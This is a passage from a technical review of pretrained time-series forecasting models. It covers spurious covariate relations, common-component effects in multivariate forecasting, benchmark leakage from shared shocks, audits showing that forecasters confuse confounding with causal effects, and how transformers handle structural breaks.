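The same set of unit tests includes the situation that Granger and Newbold studied, where both the target and the covariate are independent random walks. Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value, both with and without the covariate. Repeating the last value is the best forecast for a random walk, so Chronos-2 was close to ideal and the covariate did no visible harm.

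For Moirai, another pretrained forecaster, the relative error jumped from 1.07 to 4.75, and a third model, Toto, had a similar jump. A scoring error is a more likely explanation than spurious regression. If a program compared each forecast with the wrong random walk from the dataset, the expected ratio would be about 4.5, assuming all walks start at the same level. The errors were also just as large when the covariate was a perfect leading indicator, even though copying the covariate's last value would then work about as well as repeating the target's last value. Ghoroghchian and colleagues do not discuss these jumps.

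The test supplies only the covariate's past values. A stricter version would also supply its future values, because the forecast of a model that had learned a coincidental slope would then follow the covariate's later movements. With a slope of 0.5, the variance of the forecast error would be 25% higher than that of a forecast that repeats the last value.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with persistent series that do not wander indefinitely. When the covariate was unrelated to the target in both the history and the forecast period, Chronos-2's error was 0.800, compared with 0.802 without a covariate. The other four models also ignored it. So one unrelated series with a known future did not hurt the forecasts at this length, although many irrelevant channels together did.

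When the covariate was informative throughout the history and unrelated only in the forecast period, Chronos-2's error rose to 1.259, and its 80% prediction intervals contained the true value only 45% of the time. The fitted state-space model did almost as badly, with an error of 1.238. Nothing in the history indicated that the relation would end, so a model that had learned it correctly was bound to fail. CITRAS-FM had an error of only 0.865 because it had made little use of the covariate.

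### Common movement or specific relations?

Related series can help a forecasting model estimate the component they have in common, or one of them may carry advance information about the target. On a road network, for example, the morning rush affects all detectors at once, while an accident affects a few detectors one after another.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PRELUDE*, tested which of these accounts for the gains of seven forecasting models. These models are not in-context learners. Their developers train each one on the dataset it will forecast, so its weights can store relations between particular detectors. To collect information for target i, the models compute a weighted average over the other series j, with weights Pᵢⱼ that resemble those of group attention. Song and colleagues replaced the weights of the trained models with

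P̄ⱼ = the average of Pᵢⱼ over all targets i,

so that every target read the other series in the same way. If the gains came from specific relations, this should have removed them. Instead, all seven models kept most of the improvement that they got from other series. One model, CGTFra, kept 94% even when every series had equal weight, although it had originally chosen different sources for each target.

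Averaging favours the component that all the series share. The traffic dataset has 170 detectors. If a model gives the other 169 equal weight when forecasting one detector, a movement they all share enters the average at full strength, while a movement at only one of them enters at 1/169 of its strength. The common component also hides relations between specific series. On synthetic data, Song and colleagues looked for each target's true source by comparing delayed correlations. They found a third of the sources in the raw series and 96.7% after removing the common component.

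They call this "spurious dependency", but it does improve forecasts. The common component confounds the series, and a forecast based on it works as long as the same causes keep affecting them all. If a road closed, for instance, its detector would stop following the morning rush, and a model that kept relying on the other detectors would forecast it badly.

PRELUDE, the model that Song and colleagues propose, first estimates the component the series share, then looks for relations between particular series in what remains. Across their short-range traffic and air-quality tests, it reduced the average squared error by 6.1% compared with the strongest existing model. For traffic forecasts three steps ahead, the relations between particular series supplied 19% to 42% of the improvement over a model that uses each series alone, and for air quality 1% to 6%. When Song and colleagues searched for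 these relations without first removing the shared component, the error changed by less than 1% in all six settings tested. A model can therefore forecast accurately without identifying which series affect which, so its accuracy is poor evidence that it has done so.

It is unclear how far this applies to Chronos-2. Its group attention also forms weighted averages, but the model has many layers and must compute the weights from the context. TimesFM-3 is resistant to irrelevant channels, which indicates that at least one pretrained model can use some series and ignore others.

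### Shared shocks in training and test data

Common movements can also distort benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues define zero-shot forecasting as forecasting datasets that the model has not seen before, but such a dataset may contain a shock that also appears in the training data. For example, if a model is trained on French electricity demand up to the end of 2020 and tested on Italian demand in the spring of 2020, its training data already includes the pandemic's effect on French demand.

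The factor model shows how large the advantage could be. Suppose the target in the test period is F + e, where F is a shock common to many series, e belongs to the target alone, and both have a variance of one and are unpredictable from the past. An honest forecast has an error variance of 2. If the training data include n other series from the same period, each equal to F plus its own noise, a model that made full use of them would have an error variance of

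1 + 1/(n + 1).

This is 1.5 with one such series and 1.04 with 25. The benchmark score would improve by almost half, but the model would have no such advantage when forecasting the next shock.

To benefit, Chronos-2 would have to identify the period it is forecasting from the shape of the series, because it receives relative positions in time rather than calendar dates. The real advantage is therefore probably much smaller than this upper limit. Synthetic training series also contain no historical shocks. The problem has less effect on the measured benefit of group attention, because that comparison uses the same trained model with group attention on and off. It has more effect on comparisons with statistical methods fitted to a single series, since those methods don't use the other series.

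Information can also leak through the context. Benchmarks often test forecasts from several starting dates. If a user groups series with different forecast starting dates, the history of one may cover the forecast period of another, and group attention can pass information about the shock from the first to the second. To prevent both kinds of leak, all training data and contexts have to end before the first test period begins, including those of series that nobody is forecasting.

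Even without a leak, shared shocks make benchmark results look more certain than they are. Ansari and colleagues report that Chronos-2's lead over every competitor on fev-bench is statistically significant, with p below 10⁻⁶, but they used a test that treats the 100 tasks as independent. If the same recession or heatwave affects many of the tasks, the design effect reduces the effective sample size below 100.

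## Do forecasting models report an effect or only an association?

Someone planning prices, doses or advertising can give a forecasting model two versions of the plan as covariates and read the difference between the forecasts as the effect of changing the plan. This is risky because pretraining on observational data rewards a model for using any association, causal or not. In *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, Bai (2026) audited four forecasting models that accept such plans. On synthetic data, all four models' estimates mixed the true effect with a spurious association. On two laboratory systems, the estimates were mostly too small.

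### The confounding gap

Suppose a company wants to know how much advertising, X, raises sales, Y. Consumer demand, Z, also raises sales, and the company advertises more when demand is strong. Bai's synthetic data have this structure, although the advertising story is only an illustration:

Zₜ = 0.6Zₜ₋₁ + noise,

Xₜ = 0.5Xₜ₋₁ + αZₜ₋₁ + noise,

Yₜ = 0.5Yₜ₋₁ + βXₜ + γZₜ₋₁ + noise.

Every noise term has a variance of one. The number β is the immediate effect of advertising on sales, α is the effect of demand on advertising, and γ is the effect of demand on sales. The value of α is positive in confounded data and zero in randomized data, where the company in effect sets its advertising budget at random.

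To get a forecaster's estimate of the effect, Bai ran it twice on the same context, raised the planned path of X by a fixed amount in the second run, and divided the change in the first forecast value by that amount. The confounding gap is

average estimate from confounded contexts − average estimate from randomized contexts.

The true effect is β in both kinds of data, so a forecaster that identifies β has a gap of zero. We can calculate the gap without knowing β. However, a forecaster that doesn't use X also has a gap of zero, so Bai separately checked whether the estimate from randomized contexts was close to β.

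The result depends on which demand data the forecaster receives. Demand can be hidden, past-only (its history is in the context) or known-future (its values for the forecast period are available too). For each case, Bai derived the gap for a least-squares regression fitted to the context. The regression predicts sales from the previous period's sales, current advertising and, where available, the previous period's demand.

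Take α = β = γ = 1 and past-only demand. The regression estimates all its coefficients correctly, but it needs demand values for the forecast period, and Bai's version guesses them from planned advertising. Demand has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56. Its covariance with the next period's advertising is 1.56/(1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 2.23, and advertising has a variance of 5.20. Each extra unit of advertising therefore raises the guess about demand by 2.23/5.20 = 0.43, and the forecast rises by 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. In randomized data, advertising carries no information about demand, so the forecast rises by 1. Similar calculations give the other rows:

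| Demand | Confounded estimate | Randomized estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Past-only | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Known-future | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

With hidden demand, the randomized estimate is slightly low because the previous period's sales partly stand in for demand.

The error in the past-only row comes from treating a decision as evidence. Raising the advertising budget changes the estimate of demand even though it does not change demand itself. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments on users simulated by language models. Changing the treatment in the prompt can also change the hidden traits of the simulated user, so the treatment groups are no longer comparable.

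The past-only reference is probably too lenient. In the equations, sales in the first forecast period depend on demand in the last observed period, which is in the context. An ideal forecaster could use that value and report an effect of 1, so its gap would be zero.

### Four forecasters compared with least squares

Bai tested Chronos-2, TiRex-2, TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5. TabPFN-TS treats forecasting as a tabular problem, with time and the covariates as columns. TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3, forecasts single series and uses an additional linear regression for covariates. Each context had 512 steps, β was 1, and α and γ took values between 0 and 1.5. For every combination with confounding, Bai compared the measured gap with the gap predicted for least squares. A slope of 1 between the two means that a forecaster's gap grows as fast as the predicted gap.

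| Forecaster | Slope, hidden | Slope, past-only | Gap left with known-future demand | Randomized estimate, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% | 0.84 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% | 0.95 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | not applicable | 89% | 0.88 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% | 1.32 |

With hidden demand, the predicted gaps explained 90% to 100% of the variation in the measured gaps, so the forecasters' answers clearly depended on the confounding. The slopes understate the size of the gaps. Chronos-2's average gap with hidden demand was 0.77, almost twice the 0.41 for least squares.

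Supplying past demand hardly helped. Chronos-2's average gap was 0.73 with it, and TiRex-2's was 0.62 with or without it. TabPFN-TS could not use past demand because it discards covariates whose future is unknown. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also found limited use of such covariates on GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark. Supplying them improved Chronos-2's main error measure in only 62.5% of comparisons.

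Bai then set β to zero, so advertising had no effect. In confounded contexts with past-only demand, Chronos-2 still gave an effect of 0.47, TiRex-2 0.48 and TimesFM-2.5 0.72, compared with 0.42 for least squares. TabPFN-TS gave 0.44 even with known-future demand, where least squares correctly gives zero. In randomized contexts, all four models gave effects within 0.01 of zero.

Longer contexts reduced the gap only slightly. On the nine combinations with the strongest confounding, increasing the context from 512 to 2,048 steps reduced Chronos-2's gap from 0.98 to 0.85 with past-only demand and from 0.55 to 0.39 with known-future demand. But in randomized contexts, the size of Chronos-2's responses approached the correct value as the context grew.

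The pattern also held when Bai replaced the linear equations with curved relations. When demand was hidden, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had average gaps of 0.57 and 0.47, compared with 0.30 for a flexible regression.

Bai also used an external benchmark of simulated systems with known intervention effects, from *DoTime* (Thumm, Anthony and Chen, 2026). Chronos-2 had the lowest forecast error of the methods compared, but predicted the direction of an effect correctly only 68% of the time. A simple regression that did not adjust for confounders was correct 77% of the time.

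The audit has a single author, and only Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 were tested on the full set of combinations. Bai preregistered the experiments and decision rules before running any forecaster, but later made three changes. One replaced the original measure, which covered the whole forecast period, with the first-period estimate, because least squares did not match the theory on the original measure. The rules classed slopes from 0.6 to 1.4 as "associational". Some slopes were higher, and Bai reports the official verdict for them as "unclassified".

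### Why three forecasters exceed the reference

Bai's explanation is that these forecasters behave like a static regression, which predicts sales from advertising alone and leaves out the previous period's sales. Earlier advertising and demand still affect current sales, and a static regression attributes part of this to current advertising. Its slope is

β + γ Cov(Zₜ₋₁, Xₜ)/Var(X) + 0.5 Cov(Yₜ₋₁, Xₜ)/Var(X).

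In the worked example, this is 1 + 0.43 + 0.89 = 2.32 for confounded data and 1 + 0 + 0.33 = 1.33 for randomized data. The gap of 0.99 is 1.6 times the original regression's gap with hidden demand and 2.3 times its gap with past-only demand.

Against this new reference, the slope for Chronos-2 is 1.17 when demand is hidden and 1.07 when only past demand is given. The slopes for TiRex-2 in the same two cases are 0.95 and 0.94. The slope for TimesFM-2.5 is 1.01, and that result was certain in advance because the model's covariate component is a static regression.

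For Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, the account explains the size of the gap but not the estimates. A static regression gives 1.33 in randomized contexts, whatever the value of γ. TimesFM-2.5 gave 1.32, but Chronos-2 gave 0.84 and TiRex-2 gave 0.95. On the nine most confounded combinations with past-only demand, a static regression would give about 2.28 in confounded contexts and 1.33 in randomized ones, while Chronos-2 gave 1.72 and 0.75. Both of its estimates are lower by almost the same amount, so the gap barely changes. Chronos-2 is therefore not running a plain static regression, and it is unclear what it does instead.

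TabPFN-TS's exact match with the original reference may also be partly a coincidence, because the reference regression uses the previous period's sales and TabPFN-TS has no such column. TabPFN-TS does recover relations between variables at the same time step well. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) used a fixed formula to compute a target from three real series. With the longest context, supplying those series as covariates cut TabPFN-TS's error by more than 99%, while Chronos-2's error rose slightly.

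### Missing information and unused information

When demand is hidden, a wrong answer may be unavoidable. Bai constructed pairs of systems to separate this case from one in which a forecaster has the necessary information but does not use it. In both systems of one such pair, Z has a variance of one and X = Z + noise of variance 1. The outcomes differ:

- in the first, Y = X + Z + noise of variance 6.25, so the effect of X is 1;
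- in the second, Y = 3Z + noise of variance 2.25, so X has no effect.

In both systems, X has a variance of 2, Y has a variance of 11.25, and their covariance is 3. If the noise is normally distributed, the data on X and Y are therefore indistinguishable. If Z is hidden, every method must give the same answer for both systems, and least squares gives 3/2 = 1.5. If Z is known, including for the forecast period, a regression on X and Z gives the correct effect of X, which is 1 in one system and 0 in the other.

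The forecasters did poorly in the second case. With Z known, least squares recovered 100% of the true difference between the effects, averaged over several pairs, while Chronos-2 recovered 75% and TiRex-2 34%. With Z hidden, least squares recovered none of it and the forecasters almost none, as expected. The forecasters therefore fell short with Z known because they failed to use available information.

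On the main synthetic data, supplying known-future demand should have removed the gap, but Chronos-2 adjusted only partially, and TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 hardly adjusted. TiRex-2's gap did not shrink either, but for a different reason. Once it had future demand, its response to advertising in randomized contexts fell from 0.97 to 0.63, although the true effect was still 1. When demand had its strongest influence on sales, the response was only 0.09. TiRex-2 seems to have used demand at the expense of advertising, so supplying a confounder can worsen an estimate that was nearly right.

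### What the internal representations contain

Bai used linear probes to look for the missing information inside the models. A probe is a simple regression or classifier that predicts a property of the input from the values a network computes. Bai trained the probes on 600 contexts with varying true effects and tested them on held-out contexts.

A probe could distinguish confounded contexts from randomized ones using Chronos-2's internal values with 96% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Another probe predicted the true effect with an R² of 0.80 for randomized contexts and 0.71 for confounded ones. For TiRex-2, the accuracy was 94% and the R² values were 0.90 and 0.86. Probes predicted the size of the confounding bias poorly for both networks, with an R² of about zero for Chronos-2 and 0.15 for TiRex-2.

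Bai concludes that the encoder, the part of the network that processes the context, already contains the information needed for adjustment, and that the forecasts do not use it. The probe results show only that the network preserves the relevant information, not that it estimates the effect at any point. A probe is trained on examples labelled with the true effect, which the forecaster never receives, and a few regression statistics calculated directly from the raw context predict the effect almost perfectly.

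### Responses that are too small

Synthetic data may not resemble the systems people want to control, so Bai also used recordings from two laboratory devices called Causal Chambers. In the wind tunnel, the covariates were the loads on an intake fan and an exhaust fan, and the outcome was air pressure. In the light tunnel, the covariates were the settings of red and green light sources, and the outcome was the reading from a colour sensor. The experimenters had set the fans and lights by independent random walks, so a regression on the whole recording identifies the true effects. Within a window of 576 steps, however, two random walks often correlate by chance, as Granger and Newbold's did.

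This test addresses accidental correlates most directly, and the pretrained forecasters did not follow the correlation. With past-only data, the reference regression's error varied across windows exactly in line with the bias predicted from the accidental correlation. The responses of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 hardly changed with that predicted bias.

But the responses were also too small. In the wind tunnel, Chronos-2's response to the intake fan was 33% to 47% of the true effect, and TiRex-2's was 18% to 22%. When Bai treated the exhaust fan as the control instead, Chronos-2's response was 65% to 77% of the true effect and TiRex-2's was 39% to 44%. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2's response was 56% to 84%. Bai describes this as indifference to the covariate, but all these responses are well above 10% of the true effect, the preregistered threshold for an unresponsive model.

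Forecasters that respond weakly can still make smaller errors than a regression. The true effect of the intake fan was 16.4, so estimating zero in every window would give a typical error of 16.4. With past-only data, the typical error was 34.8 for the regression, 15.2 for TiRex-2 and 11.3 for Chronos-2. With known-future data, it was 7.9 for the regression and 10.5 for Chronos-2. The forecasters avoided the largest errors from accidental correlation but did not estimate the effect well. It is unclear why they followed confounding so closely in the synthetic data but not here.

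*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) found similarly weak responses in simulated engineering systems such as oscillators. The inputs were random signals that no hidden cause influenced, so association and effect agreed. Chronos-2's predicted effects were 33% to 80% of the true size and often had the wrong shape over time. TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely responded. Their standard covariate inputs link the outcome to the covariate's value at the same moment, while an oscillator responds to its earlier inputs. The same two forecasters responded in Bai's synthetic data because the effect measured there was immediate.

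More context did not solve this problem either. Won measured the error in the predicted effect relative to the size of the true effect. On one type of oscillator, Chronos-2's error was still 0.57 with 8,192 steps of context, while a classical model fitted to 256 steps had an error of 0.02.

The two studies are compatible. Chronos-2 also responded weakly in Bai's randomized contexts, and confounding then pushed its estimates above the true effect. In a mildly confounded context, these two errors could cancel and produce an estimate of the right size. Comparing responses in confounded and randomized contexts would reveal the errors that a check of response size alone would miss.

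Even when the history has no confounding, a model may forecast poorly for events unlike those in it. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) simulates data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks in which planned events set the covariates. When a future event repeated an earlier one, the tested models' errors were 48% to 85% lower than a simple baseline's. When the event went beyond the range in the history, their errors were at most 50% lower, and one model did worse than the baseline. In *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), errors also rose in 52 of 54 comparisons when the planned treatment had values or policies that were absent from the history.

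### Repairs through the context

One way to try to correct a forecaster without retraining it is to add examples to its context. Bai added up to eight series from randomized data to Chronos-2's context as demonstrations of an experiment. The estimate for randomized contexts rose from 0.75 to about 0.9, closer to the true value of 1, but the estimate for confounded contexts did not change, so the demonstrations did not remove the confounding.

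Won's method of adding noise to the outcome's history cut the gap by 34% when future demand was known, but by just 6% when only past demand was known. In Won's own experiments, it improved the estimated effects in all six types of simulated system. The method therefore seems to help more with weak responses than with confounding.

### Repairs through training

Changing the model's weights worked better. In interventional post-training, Bai trained Chronos-2 for a few more minutes on 3,000 synthetic series with randomized X, using the ordinary forecasting objective. Guessing demand from advertising makes forecasts worse on such data, so training discourages it. Liang and colleagues had similarly rewarded the causal answer by leaving the hidden confounder out of the query.

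The drawback was that forecasts of ordinary series became less accurate. Bai measured this on 200 hourly series from the M4 competition and tried to limit it with replay, which mixes other series into the training data so that the network retains its earlier abilities. Some versions also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added weights instead of the whole network. The table gives changes relative to the original Chronos-2:

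| Repair | Gap, past-only | Gap, known-future | Mean forecast error | Median forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight randomized demonstrations | −22% | +20% | no change | no change |
| Post-training of all weights | −78% | −82% | +47% | +10% |
| The same, with replay of real series | −67% | −70% | +32% | +23% |
| The same, with replay of synthetic series | −83% | −82% | +10% | +11% |
| Low-rank post-training, with replay of synthetic series | −54% | −63% | +1% | +2% |

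The synthetic replay series came from a generator used in pretraining the Chronos models. Bai attributes the loss of accuracy to the absence of such data, not to the interventional training itself. This explains the change in the mean, which a few very bad forecasts had raised, but not the median, which stayed about 10% worse until Bai also switched to low-rank adaptation. Won had a similar problem after 26 minutes of training on simulated engineering systems. The responses recovered to 83–96% of their true size, but the median error on ordinary series rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and mixing in unrelated series did not prevent this increase.

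With three different random seeds, the low-rank version met the preregistered target of halving the gap while raising forecast error by no more than 5%. But Bai reached this version only after many attempts, tuning on the same tests used to evaluate it. A bug in the evaluation code had also hidden how much the first ten versions raised forecast error, and all ten failed the target once Bai fixed the bug.

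Meeting the target also does not remove the ordinary confounding bias. With past-only demand, the low-rank version lowered Chronos-2's confounded estimate from 1.72 to 1.46 and raised its randomized estimate from 0.75 to 1.01. Half of the reduction in the gap between them therefore came from correcting the weak response in the randomized case. The confounded estimate is now close to the least-squares estimate of 1.42, which has the ordinary confounding bias. When advertising had no effect, the low-rank version lowered the false effect only from 0.47 to 0.41, while post-training all the weights lowered it to 0.25.

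Some of the improvement carried over to other data. The version with all weights trained cut the gap by 78% or more even when confounding was stronger than in its training data, and by about three quarters on the curved relations with hidden demand. But on the paired systems, post-training reduced the share of the identifiable difference that Chronos-2 recovered, from 75% to 61% with low-rank post-training and to 48% with post-training of all weights.

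*DoTime* provides separate evidence that the training data matter. Thumm and colleagues trained two networks of the same size, one on interventional data and one on observational data. On systems with known causal structure, the interventional network predicted the direction of change correctly 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the observational network. Giving Chronos-2 the value set by the intervention did not improve its performance. But a forecast that repeated the outcome's past average was right 67% of the time, so even the interventional network was not useful for this task.

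Neither repair gave reliable effect sizes on the laboratory devices. After post-training of all weights, Chronos-2's estimates were 63% to 73% of the intake fan's effect but 164% to 209% of the red light's. The low-rank version's estimates were 42% to 56% for the fan and 115% to 152% for the light. Training on a wider range of noise levels improved the result for the light tunnel but left the wind tunnel responses too small. Won's repaired model remained clearly less accurate than classical methods on three of four measured systems. A user would need experimental data from the system being modeled to know whether to correct an estimate up or down.

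A thermostat turns on the cooling because the room is warm, so cooling coincides with warm rooms in records of normal operation. In *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026), a standard thermal model fitted to such records predicted the direction of the cooling's effect correctly only 1% of the time. Wang instead uses a pretrained forecaster to predict what the temperature would be without heating or cooling, and a small separate model to predict their effect. The small model is trained on one to three days of experimental data, collected by deliberately changing the controls, and its equations do not allow cooling to warm a room. In simulated buildings, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 95% of the time for cooling and 85% for heating.

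## Do in-context learners notice when a relation breaks?

Suppose the company in the advertising example starts setting its budget at random. The true effect of advertising is 1 throughout, but when demand is hidden, least squares gives it a coefficient of 1.51 in the records before the change and 0.88 in the records after it. The point in a sequence where the relation between feature and outcome changes is called a structural break. A learner that notices the break can give more weight to the recent examples instead of pooling two periods with different relations.

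Transformers trained on sequences with breaks predict such sequences nearly as well as possible, but small transformers trained without breaks are still influenced by outdated examples. There is less evidence on large pretrained models, and much of it concerns changes in the level of a series rather than in a relation.

### Classical methods

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a date the analyst already knows. It compares one regression on all the data with two separate regressions, one for each side of the date. Two regressions always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With n observations and k coefficients per regression,

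F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_split) / k] / [RSS_split / (n − 2k)],

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. Take 30 observations and two coefficients, an intercept and a slope. If the pooled regression has an RSS of 60 and the two separate regressions have a combined RSS of 26, then

F = (34 / 2) / (26 / 26) = 17.

Without a break, F would exceed 3.37 only 5% of the time, so the test clearly detects one. This threshold applies when the errors are independent with the same variance in both periods and the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the largest F needs a higher threshold, about 5.9 for two coefficients in a long series.

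The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total RSS, then tests whether one more break would improve the fit more than chance would. With 100 observations, there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks, but they all draw on the same set of at most 5,050 segments. To avoid trying every combination, which would take too long, the method computes the RSS of each segment once and builds the best division of a long stretch from the best divisions of shorter ones. According to *sysbreak* (2026), a description of a software package for systems of equations, the number of operations grows at most with the square of the sample size, however many breaks there are.

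Both methods analyse a finished dataset. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, monitors data as they arrive. Let zₜ be the latest prediction error in standard deviations. A common version computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

and raises an alarm when C exceeds 5. If the average error rises from zero to one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about 10 observations. Without a change, a false alarm occurs about once in 930 observations. But this version can miss a change in slope. If the slope switches from 1 to −1 and the feature averages zero, the errors still average zero. A monitor for slopes can accumulate the product of error and feature instead, which would average −2 after this break if the feature has a variance of one.

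Bayesian averaging avoids choosing a single date. It makes a separate prediction mₖ for each candidate date k and weights it by the probability αₖ that the break occurred there:

prediction = Σₖ αₖmₖ, with αₖ proportional to prior(k) × p(observations | break at k).

Suppose the slope is 1 before a break and −1 after it, the noise has a variance of 1, and a break just before the latest observation is as likely as no break. The latest observation has x = 1 and y = −0.5. This value of y is 2.7 times as probable with a break as without one, so the probability of a break rises to 0.73. If no break can follow, the prediction for another case with x = 1 is 0.73 × (−1) + 0.27 × 1 = −0.46. Further observations would move it towards −1.

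### How a transformer can average over dates

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, proved that a transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. In their problem, the outcome is y = w₁·x + noise up to an unknown position and y = w₂·x + noise afterwards. They specified the weights of a four-layer network:

1. In the first layer, an attention head, one of the parallel units that collect information from other positions, gives equal weight to every example so far. This produces running averages of the products of the features with one another, of xy and of y². Multiplying them by the number of examples gives running sums.
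2. In the second layer, one head for each candidate date retrieves the sums as they stood at that date. The network subtracts them from the latest sums, which leaves the sums for the examples after the date.
3. The last two layers run a ridge regression for each candidate date, compute the probability of each date and average the predictions.

An example with one feature shows how the subtraction works. Suppose that after 12 examples the sum of x² is 12 and the sum of xy is 24, and that after 20 examples the sums are 20 and 16. The slope in the first 12 examples is 24/12 = 2. Subtracting the earlier sums from the later ones gives 8 and −8 for the last eight examples, so their slope is −1. A regression on all 20 examples would give 16/20 = 0.8, which is wrong for both periods.

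An attention head returns one weighted average, so it cannot retrieve the sums at several dates without blending them. The construction therefore needs one head per candidate break date. If the network receives the exact date, one head is enough. If it receives only the information that the break lies between positions 10 and 20, it needs 11 heads for the candidates and one for the latest sums. With no information about the date, the 30th prediction has 29 candidates. The theorem shows that this many heads are sufficient, but it doesn't show that every network needs them.

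The proof contains a mistake that is easy to repair. It computes the probability of each candidate date only from the examples after it, wrongly cancelling the terms for the earlier examples. Those terms differ between dates because a later date assigns more examples to the first period. With noise of variance one, each example multiplies the probability by a factor below 0.4, so leaving examples out raises the result and the formula always favours the latest candidate. The network can compute the missing terms from the sums it retrieves at each date, which already describe the earlier examples.

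### Networks trained on breaks

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, so Dudley and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples with one break at a random position from 10 to 20, and tested them on 5,000 sequences with the break at position 12. Additional position features gave some networks information about the date:

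| Information about the break | First prediction after it | Later predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact date, in advance | Error similar to a guess without data | Error falls as new examples arrive |
| Exact date, only afterwards | Error far higher | Matches the first row from the next prediction |
| Range from 10 to 20 | Error far higher | Needs several more examples to recover |
| None | Error far higher | Same as with the range |

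The last two rows agree because every training break fell between 10 and 20, so the network without information could learn the range from its training data. The exact date also helped before the break, because a network that had it could rely fully on the old relation, while the others had to allow for a break that might already have happened.

Dudley and colleagues compared the networks with two ideal methods, an oracle and Bayesian averaging over the 11 dates. The oracle receives the true date and runs a ridge regression on the current period alone. The network with the exact date closely matched the oracle, and the network with the range closely matched Bayesian averaging. The second network's delay in recovering is therefore mostly unavoidable, because even the ideal method needs a few examples to tell a break from noise.

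The high errors in the table's last three rows are puzzling because they were almost ten times the error of a guess made without data. If w₁ and w₂ are independent and equally variable, relying on the old relation should only double the error of such a guess, and even an exact reversal of the relation would only quadruple it.

In another test, the new coefficients were almost exactly the negative of the old ones. The best strategy here is to keep the old examples but flip the sign of their outputs, and the network given the exact date of the break came close to it. So training can teach a network how the two periods are related as well as where to separate them. The main results also held for trajectories of 40 states from linear dynamical systems, in which each state depends on the one before.

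### Giving a pretrained model the date

Dudley and colleagues then gave TabPFN the dates of real events. The first dataset contained windows of 30 time steps around health policy changes in Thailand between 1980 and 2021. TabPFN received the other windows as context and forecast the next three values in the target window. Adding the distance to the policy change reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage faded after the change as data from the new period accumulated. All versions received an indicator of whether the policy should raise or lower the number of cases, so a user would have to supply the direction as well as the date.

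The second dataset contained daily values of the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index. The added feature was the number of business days to the nearest announcement by the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. For both series, the error was lowest with the plain number of days, slightly higher with a sine and cosine version of that number, and highest without the feature. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* calls this task volatility forecasting, but the models predicted the next day's value.

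These experiments show that a pretrained model can use a date it is given, but not that it can find one itself. The same is true of a retail example from Ansari and colleagues, in which a shop closes for a long period. Without further information, Chronos-2's forecasts became very uncertain. When given a covariate marking the days the shop was open, the model forecast the closure with narrow intervals and anticipated the reopening.

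### Breaks unlike those in training

In the synthetic tests, every training sequence had exactly one break, and the test break was within the training range of 10 to 20. Dudley and colleagues do not report results for earlier or later breaks, or for sequences with two breaks or none.

Suppose the slope changes from 1 to −1 after position 25. The ideal predictor for the training data assumes that the only break has already happened by then, so the best it can do is place the break at position 20 and treat everything later as one period. At position 30, that period contains five examples with the old slope and four with the new one. If all carry equal weight, the estimated slope is (5 − 4)/9 = 0.11, while the true slope is −1. A break at position 5 would eventually cause less error, because the predictor would lose only the five examples between the true break and position 10. A trained network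 might do better or worse in either case.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) introduced pretraining on changing relations for tabular models. Nguyen and colleagues tested this pretraining on mostly different kinds of shift and found that it did not help on average.

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables. Each training sequence used only one function, so the networks had never seen a relation break within a sequence. At test time, the context switched from a linear function to a quadratic one, with up to 20 examples of each. With more than two quadratic examples and no linear ones, the error was almost always close to zero. Linear examples before the switch usually raised the error, and the more there were, the more quadratic examples the network needed to recover.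 Each additional quadratic example helped less than the one before. The same happened when the context switched from quadratic to linear.

Networks trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest when the examples switched from linear to quadratic, and networks trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. But the networks that recovered fastest did much worse when the examples switched from quadratic to linear, so their fast recovery probably reflects a preference for the functions they had trained on last rather than an ability to detect breaks.

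Rød and colleagues did not compare their networks with an ideal method, and it is unclear what that method would be. Their training data had no noise, so a sequence with a switch has zero probability under every training task, and the Bayesian account makes no prediction for it. The contrast with the previous study still suggests that seeing breaks during pretraining matters, although the two studies used different functions.

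### Pretrained models without a hint

Text on the internet contains many changes of topic, style and data source, so a language model may learn about breaks without any special training. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, a prompt containing only random numbers. The first 1,000 had a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and then the mean jumped to 700.

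The model's predictions quickly moved to the new mean. Their spread first widened, then returned to its correct value after about 300 numbers. A Bayesian observer that assumes there is no break would adapt far more slowly. After 300 new numbers, its predicted mean would be

(1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 = 392,

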